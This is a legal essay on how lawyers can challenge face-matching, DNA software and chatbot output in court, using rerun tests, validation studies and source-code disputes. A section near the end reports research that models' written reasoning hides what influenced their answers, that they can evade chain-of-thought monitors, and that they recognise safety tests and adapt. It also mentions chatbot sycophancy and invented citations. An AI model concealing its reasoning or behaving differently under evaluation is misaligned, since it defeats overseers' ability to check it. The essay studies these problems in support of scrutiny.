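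People often call a face-matching program biased if it makes more false matches among groups that were scarce in its training photographs. This is a serious fault, but it is not a motive to favour prosecutors over Dunn. His lawyer should present the fault as a limit on the program's capacity and look for its error rate on people like him.

A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user is the closest thing it has to a witness's bias. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people often prefer answers that support what they already think. Hobbs might favour the manufacturer whoever questioned him, but a chatbot may agree with both the worker's lawyer and the manufacturer's lawyer when each questions it. The lawyer therefore needs the actual prompt, not just general evidence of this tendency, because the prompt shows which answer the user wanted. One example is the prompt that asked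 ChatGPT to show that 3M was "0% at fault".

### Capacity

Attacks on capacity can work better against a machine than against a person, because a validation study can measure how often a program makes mistakes. The worker's lawyer can prove that Hobbs was not wearing his glasses, but nobody knows how often he makes mistakes without them. Dunn's lawyer should ask for the software's false-match rate on dark, blurred images, measured on the version used in the case, because an update can change it.

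Roth warns that developers often test their software under better conditions than those in real cases. Laboratories tend to use DNA software on samples that are too degraded or mixed for human analysts. TrueAllele's developer advertised that the program always gives an answer, even for the most challenging mixtures. A lawyer could use that claim against the program, since a careful analyst sometimes has to say that a sample shows nothing.

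Some output is also hard to check. DNA programs report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA result is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. Tests on samples from known people can show how often a program wrongly includes someone, but not directly whether a ratio of one million in a particular case should have been one thousand, because nobody knows the true ratio.

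Researchers can still detect exaggeration by running many tests. If a program's ratios are sound, no more than about one in 1,000 people who did not contribute should receive a ratio of 1,000 or higher. If ten in 1,000 do, the program is overstating the evidence.

Poor maintenance can also reduce a machine's capacity, but a lawyer has to show that it did. In *Turcotte v. Director of Revenue* (1992), a Missouri appeals court held that the state's failure to file maintenance reports on time did not impeach a breath-test machine's accuracy. That seems right, because a late report shows only that an official was slow. A report that the machine had been reading too high would be much better evidence of inaccuracy.

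A program can also produce a wrong result because someone gave it bad information. In England and Wales, criminal courts admit a machine's statement that depends on information from a person only if someone proves the information was accurate. Prosecutors there might have to prove that the clerk attached Dunn's name to the right photograph. American law has no such general rule, so Dunn's lawyer would probably have to discover the mistake and prove it.

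### Character and convictions

The rules on character do not sensibly apply to machines. Rules 608 and 609 rest on the assumption that someone who has lied or broken the law is more likely to lie under oath, but a program takes no oath and cannot be convicted of a crime.

The lawyer might use the developer's record instead. Roth thinks a programmer's dishonest character is relevant because it makes deception in the program's design more likely. If the programmer does not testify, the existing rules would probably keep this evidence out. Rule 404 generally bars using a person's character to prove how that person acted on a particular occasion, and its exception for witnesses would not apply. If the programmer does testify, the lawyer can use Rules 608 and 609 as usual.

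Courts have been reluctant to let a company's crimes be used to discredit its employees. In *Walden v. Georgia-Pacific* (1997), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia did not let a party impeach employees with their company's conviction for a crime in which they had played no part. The same caution makes sense for products. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests is poor evidence that the clock in one of its cars is wrong. The cheating would matter a great deal in a dispute over readings from the same emissions software, but then the lawyer would be proving a fault in that software and would not need to argue about the company's character.

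A model's past invented citations are not character evidence either, and the rule on other accidents suits them better. In product defect suits, American courts usually admit evidence of other accidents only if the circumstances were substantially similar. Under that test, the manufacturer's lawyer could show that the same version of the toxicologist's chatbot had invented other articles about the same solvent, but not that an older version had invented divorce cases. Without an error rate, even similar examples reveal little about how reliable the model is.

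The lawyer may also find that another judge has excluded the program's output. This raises the same problem as an earlier judge's finding that Hobbs was not believable. Jurors may take the ruling as proof that the program does not work, even though the judge may have excluded the output because a laboratory had not done the necessary tests. The lawyer should prove the fault itself and leave out the ruling.

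### Earlier inconsistent output

Rule 801(d)(1)(A), even as amended this month, covers only the earlier statements of a witness who testifies and faces cross-examination. A program can do neither, so the rule does not apply to its earlier output. But the output is not hearsay, so Dunn's lawyer does not need the rule and could have offered the output as proof even before the amendment.

The rulemakers accepted Hobbs's earlier statement as proof because he would be in the courtroom to explain it. Oddly, a program's earlier output is easier to admit, even though it lacks that safeguard.

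Inconsistent output can be strong evidence of error even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the investigator runs ten frames of the factory's footage through the program, all showing the same thief. It returns Dunn's name six times and other people's names four times. Whoever the thief is, at least four of the ten searches were wrong.

The lawyer must be clear about why the other names matter. If the lawyer offers them only to show that the program gives unstable results, jurors need not believe that any of the names is correct, and the lawyer should not have to prove that the program is reliable. But if the lawyer argues that one of the other people named is the real thief, the argument relies on the program being right, and the redrafted Rule 707 would require the lawyer to prove that the program was reliable enough to identify that person.

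A human witness gets a chance to explain an inconsistency. Roth suggests that courts might one day allow lawyers to question machines that can answer, either before the jury or in a deposition. A lawyer could then give an expert system different facts and see whether its conclusion changes. Questioning would be much less useful for finding out why a chatbot gave a particular answer last month, because the chatbot would write a new explanation that might have nothing to do with how it produced that answer.

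Consistent output is limited evidence of accuracy, because a program can repeat the same error, just as a misadjusted bathroom scale shows the same wrong weight every morning. If Dunn's lawyer says that the program is unstable, the prosecutors can respond by running it again, but a repeated match would not rebut the charge that it handles blurred images badly.

An earlier match would be more helpful if the lawyer claimed that the developer had altered the software to help the prosecution. As in *Tome*, the timing would matter, because a match from a version written before the developer had any connection with the case would be good evidence that the alteration did not produce the result.

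### Contradiction

Impeachment by contradiction applies fully to machines. If passport records show that Dunn was in Portugal on the night of the theft, his lawyer does not need an expert, the program's code or any theory of what went wrong, because jurors who believe the records will know that the match is false.

Courts should keep some limit on evidence about side issues. Suppose the program also misidentified a delivery driver that week. If Hobbs had made this mistake, a judge might stop the lawyer from calling the driver to prove it, because the driver has nothing to do with the theft. For a program, the judge should ask whether the cause of that mistake could also have caused an error in the theft case. The judge should hear about a mistake on another dark image from the loading-door camera, but not one on a sunny street photograph.

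Contradiction works only when there is independent evidence. If Dunn was at home asleep, he may have no records that contradict the match, and his lawyer will then have to rely on the program's limits and inconsistencies.

### What judges should tell jurors about machines

The draft note also advises judges to consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. Furman's committee saw this as a partial answer to the lack of cross-examination.

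The committee calls the warning a "limiting instruction", which usually means an instruction to use evidence for one purpose and not another. This warning does not restrict how jurors may use the output, and it resembles the old warnings about accomplices. Judge Parker's objection to the falsus in uno instruction applies here too, since most jurors already know that machines make mistakes. Unless judges give the warning in every case, jurors might also take it as a sign that the judge distrusts this particular machine.

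Yet jurors may need some warning. Roth worries that they may defer too readily to a machine's apparent objectivity. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. They convicted hundreds of Post Office branch managers, many of them on figures from Horizon, accounting software that turned out to be faulty.

She also worries that jurors may reject accurate machines because they seem complicated. A general warning would make this worse, because it casts the same doubt on a well-tested breath-test machine as on an untested chatbot. Her better suggestion is to tell jurors about the particular features that could mislead them. For a photograph, these might include the lens, angle and camera position.

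In Dunn's case, a useful instruction would explain that the score is not the probability that he is the thief and tell jurors to consider the size of the search and the quality of the image. The expected number of false matches should come from a witness or an agreed statement, because many states restrict judges' comments on the evidence.

Roth also considers requiring other evidence to support a machine's result, as some states do for an accomplice's testimony. That evidence could be a result from another machine. She points out that this rule would have ended Hillary's case before trial, since the two DNA programs disagreed.

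A second program's match adds less if that program tends to make the same mistakes as the first. The search that found Dunn would produce about five false matches on average. If another program had the same error rate and its errors were independent, it would almost never repeat one of them. But if both programs had trained on similar photographs and the second repeated a fifth of the first's mistakes, both programs would return the same false match once per search on average. Evidence of a different kind, such as the location of Dunn's phone, would support the match to him much better.

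### A version of "false in one thing" for machines

The best argument for the modern instructions on the maxim is that a lying witness has already broken the oath, but this argument does not apply to software.

The maxim could still make some sense where people deliberately designed a machine to mislead. If jurors find that engineers rigged emissions software for one test, they have good reason to distrust its readings in other tests. Even then, the engineers are the ones who deceived, and their deceit casts doubt mainly on output they had some reason to falsify.

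The maxim is harder to apply to systems that learn to mislead, because it may be that nobody intended the falsehood. But if a system has learned to withhold information when this helps it reach a goal, jurors should expect it to do so again in similar conditions, whether or not it "meant" to mislead.

For ordinary errors, a jury instruction should address cause and omit intent. A judge could tell jurors to consider what caused a proven error, whether the same cause could have affected the result in this case, and how often the system has been right on similar tasks. In the toxicologist's case, this would direct jurors' doubts to the chatbot's other work on the solvent and away from the blood tests.

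### When a person adopts a machine's words

Jurors often hear a machine's output from a person who has adopted it. The toxicologist signed her reference list, so it became her statement, and the manufacturer's lawyer can impeach her in every way the rules allow. The best questions are about what she checked. The chatbot's record of inventing sources matters mainly because it shows how risky it was to sign without checking.

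In South Africa, a computer printout can become hearsay merely because someone signs it. Roth criticises rules that treat machine output as a person's hearsay, because they assume that questioning the person is enough to test the machine. She points out that expert witnesses sometimes do little more than copy out a machine's result. The result can be wrong even when such an expert is honest, careful and well qualified.

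A better approach would follow Rule 806, which lets the other side attack both a witness and the absent person whose statement the witness repeats. The other side should have the same choice when a witness repeats a machine's answer. Attacking the honesty of the investigator who searched for Dunn would gain little, so the lawyer should concentrate on the program and on how she chose the image. If an expert wrote most of a report and used a chatbot for a few references, the lawyer should concentrate on the expert.

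A company can also adopt a machine's words by putting a chatbot on its website. Suppose the manufacturer's chatbot told customers that the solvent was safe without a mask, and the worker's lawyer offers that answer against the company. Roth allows that the law might, in fairness, attribute a machine's output to the people responsible for it, as it attributes employees' statements to an employer. The manufacturer should still be allowed to prove the chatbot wrong, just as it could contradict its own employee.

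### The rules compared

| Rule | Purpose for people | Machine counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Shows a reason to favour one side | A developer's stake in the case, a party's choice among programs, or a prompt that invites agreement | Applies, but training data belongs under capacity |
| Capacity | Shows limits on what the witness could see or remember | Error rates in similar conditions, poor maintenance, bad input | Applies, often with better evidence than for people |
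| Character for untruthfulness | Suggests that a person who has lied may lie again | None; past errors resemble other accidents with the same product | Does not apply; admit similar errors, preferably as a rate |
| Criminal convictions | Suggests disregard for the law and the oath | None; a developer's conviction concerns the developer | Does not apply, unless the developer testifies |
| Earlier inconsistent statements | Show that the witness was wrong at least once | Different output about the same fact | Applies without Rule 801(d)(1)(A), because the output is not hearsay |
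| Contradiction | Proves that the testimony is false | Independent evidence that the output is false | Applies completely |
| Earlier consistent statements | Answer a charge of invention or improper motive | The same result from an earlier version or a repeated run | Applies narrowly, because a machine can repeat the same error |
| False in one thing, false in everything | Lets jurors distrust a deliberate liar | Deliberate rigging by designers, or an error whose cause affects other output | Does not apply in its usual form; ask about the cause of the error |

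## How an opponent can test a machine's answer

Dunn's lawyer can attack the face match by proving that the program gives unstable results, fails on dark images or received bad input. A lawyer could get much of the proof against Hobbs, the forklift driver, by asking questions in court, but most of the work of testing a machine happens before trial. That work is easier than cross-examination in one respect, because a lawyer can run the same query hundreds of times, and no judge would allow that with a human witness.

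### Asking the same question again

Suppose the manufacturer in the solvent case offers a language model's answer that the worker's exposure was too low to damage his liver. The worker's lawyer wants to find out whether the model would give that answer again.

It might not. A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from the likely ones, and a setting called the temperature controls the amount of randomness. The lawyer should work in stages:

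1. Record the exact version of the model, the date, the settings and everything that reached the model with the question. This includes attached documents, earlier messages, search results and any instructions that the software's operator added out of the user's sight.
2. Decide in advance how many times to ask, put the same question in a new conversation each time, and keep every answer.
3. Reword the question without changing its meaning, for example by asking whether the exposure was high enough to cause harm.
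4. Change one fact that should make no difference, such as the worker's surname.
5. Change one fact that should matter. If the model gives the same answer when the dose is ten times higher, it may not be using the dose at all.

The lawyer also has to repeat each changed version many times, because a single different answer could be ordinary randomness. The last stage resembles the hypothetical questions that lawyers ask human experts. Roth suggests giving the other side access to a machine before trial so that they can try different inputs in this way.

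Suppose the lawyer asks the original question twenty times, and in six of the runs the model answers that the exposure *was* high enough. Both answers cannot be right, so at least six of the twenty are wrong, and the manufacturer can no longer present its answer as a stable result. The model disagreed with that answer in 30 percent of the runs, but with so few runs its real rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. The majority answer could still be wrong, because a model trained on a popular mistake will repeat it most of the time.

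If all twenty runs agree, the model may still be unstable. A model that deviates 10 percent of the time will show no deviation in twenty runs about 12 percent of the time (0.9 to the 20th power is about 0.12). It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent and 44 to bring it below 1 percent.

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement among reruns doesn't prove that an answer is right. Suppose that a model gets 80 of 100 similar questions right, and that twenty reruns of each question agree completely on 70 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. An answer that passes this test has about a 10 percent chance of being wrong (8 out of 78), compared with 20 percent before the test. An answer that fails has a 55 percent chance of being wrong (12 out of 22).

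If a program's settings leave no randomness, asking it the same question twenty times gives no more information than asking once. Many face-matching programs give the same score for the same image every time, so Dunn's lawyer should ask for searches with a slightly different crop, a different brightness or the next frame of the footage.

Some specialists already repeat runs as part of their work. TrueAllele, a DNA program, uses a random search to work out whose DNA might be in a mixture. According to DiFiore (2022) in *People v Wakefield*, the analyst checks whether the results show "concordance" and can run the program for longer if they don't.

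### Keeping every run

A lawyer who wants a particular answer can exploit the randomness in a model's output by asking repeatedly. If the model gives that answer only 10 percent of the time, asking twenty times has about an 88 percent chance of producing it at least once. The lawyer could then put that one answer in evidence, or use one odd answer to discredit a fairly stable system, so jurors need to know how many times each side asked.

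In federal criminal cases, the Jencks Act requires prosecutors to hand over earlier statements by their witnesses. Roth would extend this idea to machines, requiring prosecutors who use a DNA program to disclose every run on the sample, including those under different assumptions. However, two federal appeals courts have rejected attempts to treat computer output as a "statement" under the Act.

Roth also describes a problem with fingerprint searches that resembles the one in Dunn's case. The federal database returns the ten closest prints, and a human analyst decides whether any is a match. Officials generally refuse to show the defence the other near matches. In Dunn's case, the other names and their scores could matter a great deal, especially if the second-highest score was 91.

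### When the model has changed

Reruns are informative only if the lawyer can use the same model. Developers often update chatbots and withdraw old versions, while a lawsuit can take years. If the worker's lawyer has to use a newer model, an opposite answer is a second opinion from a different system and doesn't show that the old model was unstable. If the newer model agrees, that doesn't help the manufacturer show that the old model was stable.

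The worker is in a worse position here than with Hobbs's deposition. The worker's lawyer questioned Hobbs before he died, but nobody on the worker's side ever had a chance to test the old model.

Specialist software can disappear in the same way. In a separate opinion in *Wakefield*, Judge Rivera noted that TrueAllele had gone through 25 version numbers since 1999, and that its developer, Mark Perlin, testified that his team "made no effort to preserve" earlier versions.

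A party that plans to rely on a model's answer can reduce the problem by saving the settings and asking the developer to keep the version available. Preserving the version is easier with open-weight models, because anyone can download the files and store an exact copy. If the party offering the answer did not save the settings or try to preserve the version, the judge has good reason to give the answer little weight.

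### Asking the model to explain itself

A lawyer may also be tempted to ask the model why it gave its answer. The judge in *Weber* did something similar when he asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Thomas Allman, a retired lawyer, praised the *Weber* ruling in January 2026, when the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard witnesses on draft Rule 707. He also suggested presuming AI output inadmissible unless someone can credibly explain it. That explanation would have to come from a source other than the model.

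Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of calculations inside the model estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. The model answered correctly, but when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

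Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, even though it might seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. Another Anthropic team tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. An opponent who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence. Both models are old now, so these percentages may not hold for current ones.

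A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that such monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

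The newest models may write down less of their reasoning, which would leave an opponent less to examine. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), summarises tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The best earlier model that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could also write a tidy explanation that omits most of its reasoning.

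The worker's lawyer should therefore check the claims in the model's explanation. If the explanation cites a study, the lawyer can read the study. If it gives the low dose as the reason for the answer, the lawyer can ask again with a higher dose and see whether the answer changes. If the study doesn't support the explanation, or the answer stays the same, that would be worth showing the jury, because the manufacturer could no longer rely on the explanation to make the answer look well reasoned.

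### Whether a model behaves the same under test

Some models can tell when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answer evaluators expect.

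These findings mostly concern tests for misconduct, such as whether a model will break out of a restricted environment. They don't show that a model calculates a solvent dose differently when a question looks like a test, and it is hard to see why it would. The risk of a changed answer is greater for questions about the model's own conduct, such as whether it would slant a report to please a client. If an opponent asks the model that directly, a reassuring answer is almost no evidence of what it would do.

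Lawyers can limit the problem by making the test look like the original use. The prompt should be the one the expert typed, with the same attachments, and should not mention a lawsuit or an experiment. Records of ordinary use are better, since the model produced them before anyone planned to test it. In *Concord*, the music publishers' case, the judge ordered a sample of 5 million past prompts and answers, which avoids the problem almost entirely.

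### What a validation study can show

Asking a system the same question repeatedly measures how stable its answer is, but to learn how often such answers are right, someone has to test the system on many cases with known answers.

These studies produce at least two kinds of error rate. A face-matching program can match photographs of two different people, or it can miss a match between two photographs of the same person. Its operators can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, usually by changing the score at which the program reports a match. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each kind occurs. If 99 of every 100 test pairs show different people, a program that never reports a match is 99 percent accurate but misses every true match.

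A program that makes no false matches in 300 independent comparisons could still plausibly have a false match rate as high as 1 in 100. Dunn's prosecutors would need about 30,000 comparisons without a false match to show that their program's rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The test cases also have to resemble the case in court. In *Wakefield*, prosecutors used TrueAllele to analyse DNA from a murder victim's home. A New York State Police laboratory had tested the program on mixtures from known people, with up to four contributors and varying amounts of DNA. Ranajit Chakraborty, a defence expert who had sat on the state subcommittee that approved TrueAllele, said the subcommittee had not seen evidence about certain complex mixtures. DiFiore replied that most of the samples in the case were simple mixtures of two people, one of them the victim. That reasoning was sound in Wakefield's case, but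 it would not support using the program on a four-person mixture.

Published test questions may have been in a language model's training text. The model can then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, so researchers need new questions.

An opponent can also check whether the version of the software used in the case has been tested. In a murder case against Corey Pickett, the organisation Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on his samples was newer than every validation study the prosecutors cited. An update may improve the software overall, but nobody can know that without rerunning at least some of the old tests.

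### Who ran the tests

Perlin had taken part in most of the roughly 25 validation studies of TrueAllele. DiFiore thought a court could still find the program generally accepted, because journals had required Perlin to disclose his interest, laboratories had run four studies without him, and nobody disputed the results. Rivera objected that Perlin had taken part in all nine of the studies actually put in evidence, and that outsiders had not been able to evaluate the code. She would have excluded TrueAllele's results, but she voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming.

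Rivera's concern is serious, but the developer's involvement is not a reason to ignore a study. Someone has to test a new program before independent laboratories will buy it, and usually the developer is the only one available to do it. It is better to check whether the developer's results agree with those of testers who would have been happy to find a fault. A police laboratory only partly fits that description, since it wants to use the program.

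A method needs testing even if courts have long accepted it. In *State v. French G. Lee* (Rabner, 2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered fingerprint evidence against a man accused of burgling the same restaurant twice. Courts had accepted such evidence for about a century. The older federal rulings predate research on how often examiners make mistakes, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*, and the court ordered a full hearing. Much of that research consists of "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners prints with known sources and count the errors without asking how the examiners reached their conclusions. The same design works for AI systems that nobody can fully explain.

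### The dispute over DNA software

A validation study tests only some kinds of input, so it can miss a fault that appears in rare conditions. Defence lawyers have therefore asked to read programs' **source code**, the instructions that programmers write. Most of the rulings on these requests concern DNA software.

These programs matter most when a sample contains a little DNA from several people. In *Wakefield*, the state laboratory's analyst could use only 4 of the 15 standard locations on the genome for a stain on the back of the victim's collar. She calculated a 1 in 1,088 chance that an unrelated person had contributed. TrueAllele also used faint signals that the laboratory's method ignored, and calculated that the DNA result was 170 quintillion times more probable if Wakefield had contributed than if an unrelated Black person had. Both results linked Wakefield to the stain, and the defence's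 trial expert agreed that his DNA was on the collar. But jurors could not judge whether the larger figure was justified.

Programs can also disagree about whether to include someone, as STRmix and TrueAllele did in Oral Hillary's case. They disagree partly because developers make choices on uncertain points. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's creators, testified in that case that he had chosen to treat likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. With a different cut-off, the same calculation could lead to a different report. Roth thinks a public committee should make such choices instead of the programmers.

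Early attempts to obtain code failed. In 2015, a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the code of TrueAllele, a DNA program, to Martell Chubbs, whom prosecutors had charged with a 1977 murder (Open Casebook's *Trustworthiness & Transparency* reprints the ruling). New York's highest court was stricter about DNA programs in *People v. Williams* (2020). *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) explains that a slim majority held that a trial court should not have admitted a program's output without a full hearing on whether scientists generally accepted it.

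The strongest ruling for the defence is the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), which arose from a fatal shooting in Jersey City. TrueAllele linked Pickett to DNA samples from a revolver that were unsuitable for ordinary analysis. His lawyers asked for the software's code before cross-examining Perlin, and the trial judge refused.

The appeals court reversed the refusal. It held that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" can examine the code under a protective order, which forbids sharing it. The judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how to protect the company's secrets; and anything else relevant to the case. The court distinguished between whether a method is valid and whether software carries it out correctly, and wrote that nobody independent had ever checked the latter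 for TrueAllele.

The New Jersey court also relied on the findings of earlier reviews. When a federal judge opened the code of FST, a program New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions, the review showed that the program did not work as intended. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the same New Jersey court overturned a conviction in *State v. Rochat* in 2022, partly because prosecutors had not shown that FST was generally accepted.

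The other examples in *Pickett* are weaker. A code review can find many faults without showing that any of them matters to the result in court. STRmix (2021) protested that some of the briefs in the case had made incorrect statements about its program. Roth notes that STRmix's makers had acknowledged coding errors but maintained that these could only understate the evidence against a suspect. An expert who reviewed the Alcotest, New Jersey's breath-test machine, counted 19,500 errors but thought that only nine could affect a reading, and he could not say with reasonable certainty that any had produced a false one. The court kept the results in evidence, and the state's highest court required changes to the program.

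*Wakefield* and *Pickett* answer different questions, although they seem to contradict each other. DiFiore held that the defence did not need the code to challenge general acceptance, because the validation studies addressed that issue. She treated whether the code worked as intended as a separate question. The defendant, Wakefield, had also demanded the code from prosecutors who did not have it, and had never filed a motion showing a particular need for it. New York Appellate Digest (2022) describes it as an open question whether a later defendant could get the code under a protective order.

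### What access achieved in *Caneiro*

*State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025) shows that a defendant may gain little from access to a program's code. Caneiro was accused of murdering four people, and prosecutors had used two versions of the program STRmix on the DNA evidence. A defence expert, Nathan Adams, had three days with the code of one version. He could not build a working copy from it, so he could not run the program or confirm that this was the code used in the case.

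Judge Lemieux gave Adams's opinions minimal weight. He faulted Adams for not asking the developer for help, since another defence expert who had trouble with the other version had asked for help and received it. Adams could point to departures from software engineering standards but not to any specific fault in the code. A third expert, Mats Heimdahl, criticised the order in which the developers had built STRmix and compared the program to a car he did not need to test-drive. Lemieux called this criticism superficial because Heimdahl assumed that a program built that way must contain errors.

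The judge found the program reliable, and a jury convicted Caneiro in 2026. He was right that a sloppy development process does not prove a wrong answer. But the defence had little chance of finding a specific fault in a program that its expert could not run. Access should include a working copy, a way to try new inputs, and technical help from the developer.

Running the program matters even more for language models, because their code reveals so little. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine a model's answers, and nobody can read them as a list of instructions. In a 1975 tax prosecution, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted testing as a substitute for fuller disclosure. The defendant wanted the tax agency's earlier lists of people who had not filed returns, to look for mistakes. The court refused because the defendant's expert could test the agency's computer system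 before trial.

### Cost and trade secrets

Developers object to disclosure partly because of the time a review would take. Perlin told the *Pickett* court that TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code, and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all. The arithmetic is correct for a person working normal hours who reads every line. It would make more sense for a reviewer to run the program on test cases and read the code responsible for any odd results.

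He also argued that the code was a trade secret and that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. He said the defence did not need the code because his company had published the method and let people try the program online. The court answered that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing commercial information, not to keep relevant evidence from a defendant.

The company's inspection terms weakened its position. The defence's expert could make handwritten notes under video surveillance and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for any breach. Adams, who was also the expert in *Pickett*, doubted that anyone would agree to those terms. The state's attorney general conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution.

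Even on fair terms, few defendants could pay for a challenge like Caneiro's, which took twelve days of hearings, more than 180 exhibits and five defence experts. Repeating a question is much cheaper. Anyone who can use the same chatbot, including a person without a lawyer, can ask it twenty times in an afternoon. A lawyer should have an investigator do it, because somebody may have to testify about the results and lawyers usually cannot be witnesses in their own cases.

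Dunn's lawyer may not have that option, since a company can refuse to sell its face-matching program to anyone except the police. The lawyer would then need a court order letting an expert run test images on the investigator's system, and the judge may first ask for some evidence of a fault, which the lawyer may not have without the test.

At the January hearing, Allman said that anyone who offers AI output without an expert is a fool, because the other side will discredit the witness on cross-examination by asking about inputs and error rates. Capra replied that police officers already present facial recognition results without an expert in criminal cases, and that "it seems to be working." A likely reason is that the defence lawyers in those cases had no test results to ask about.
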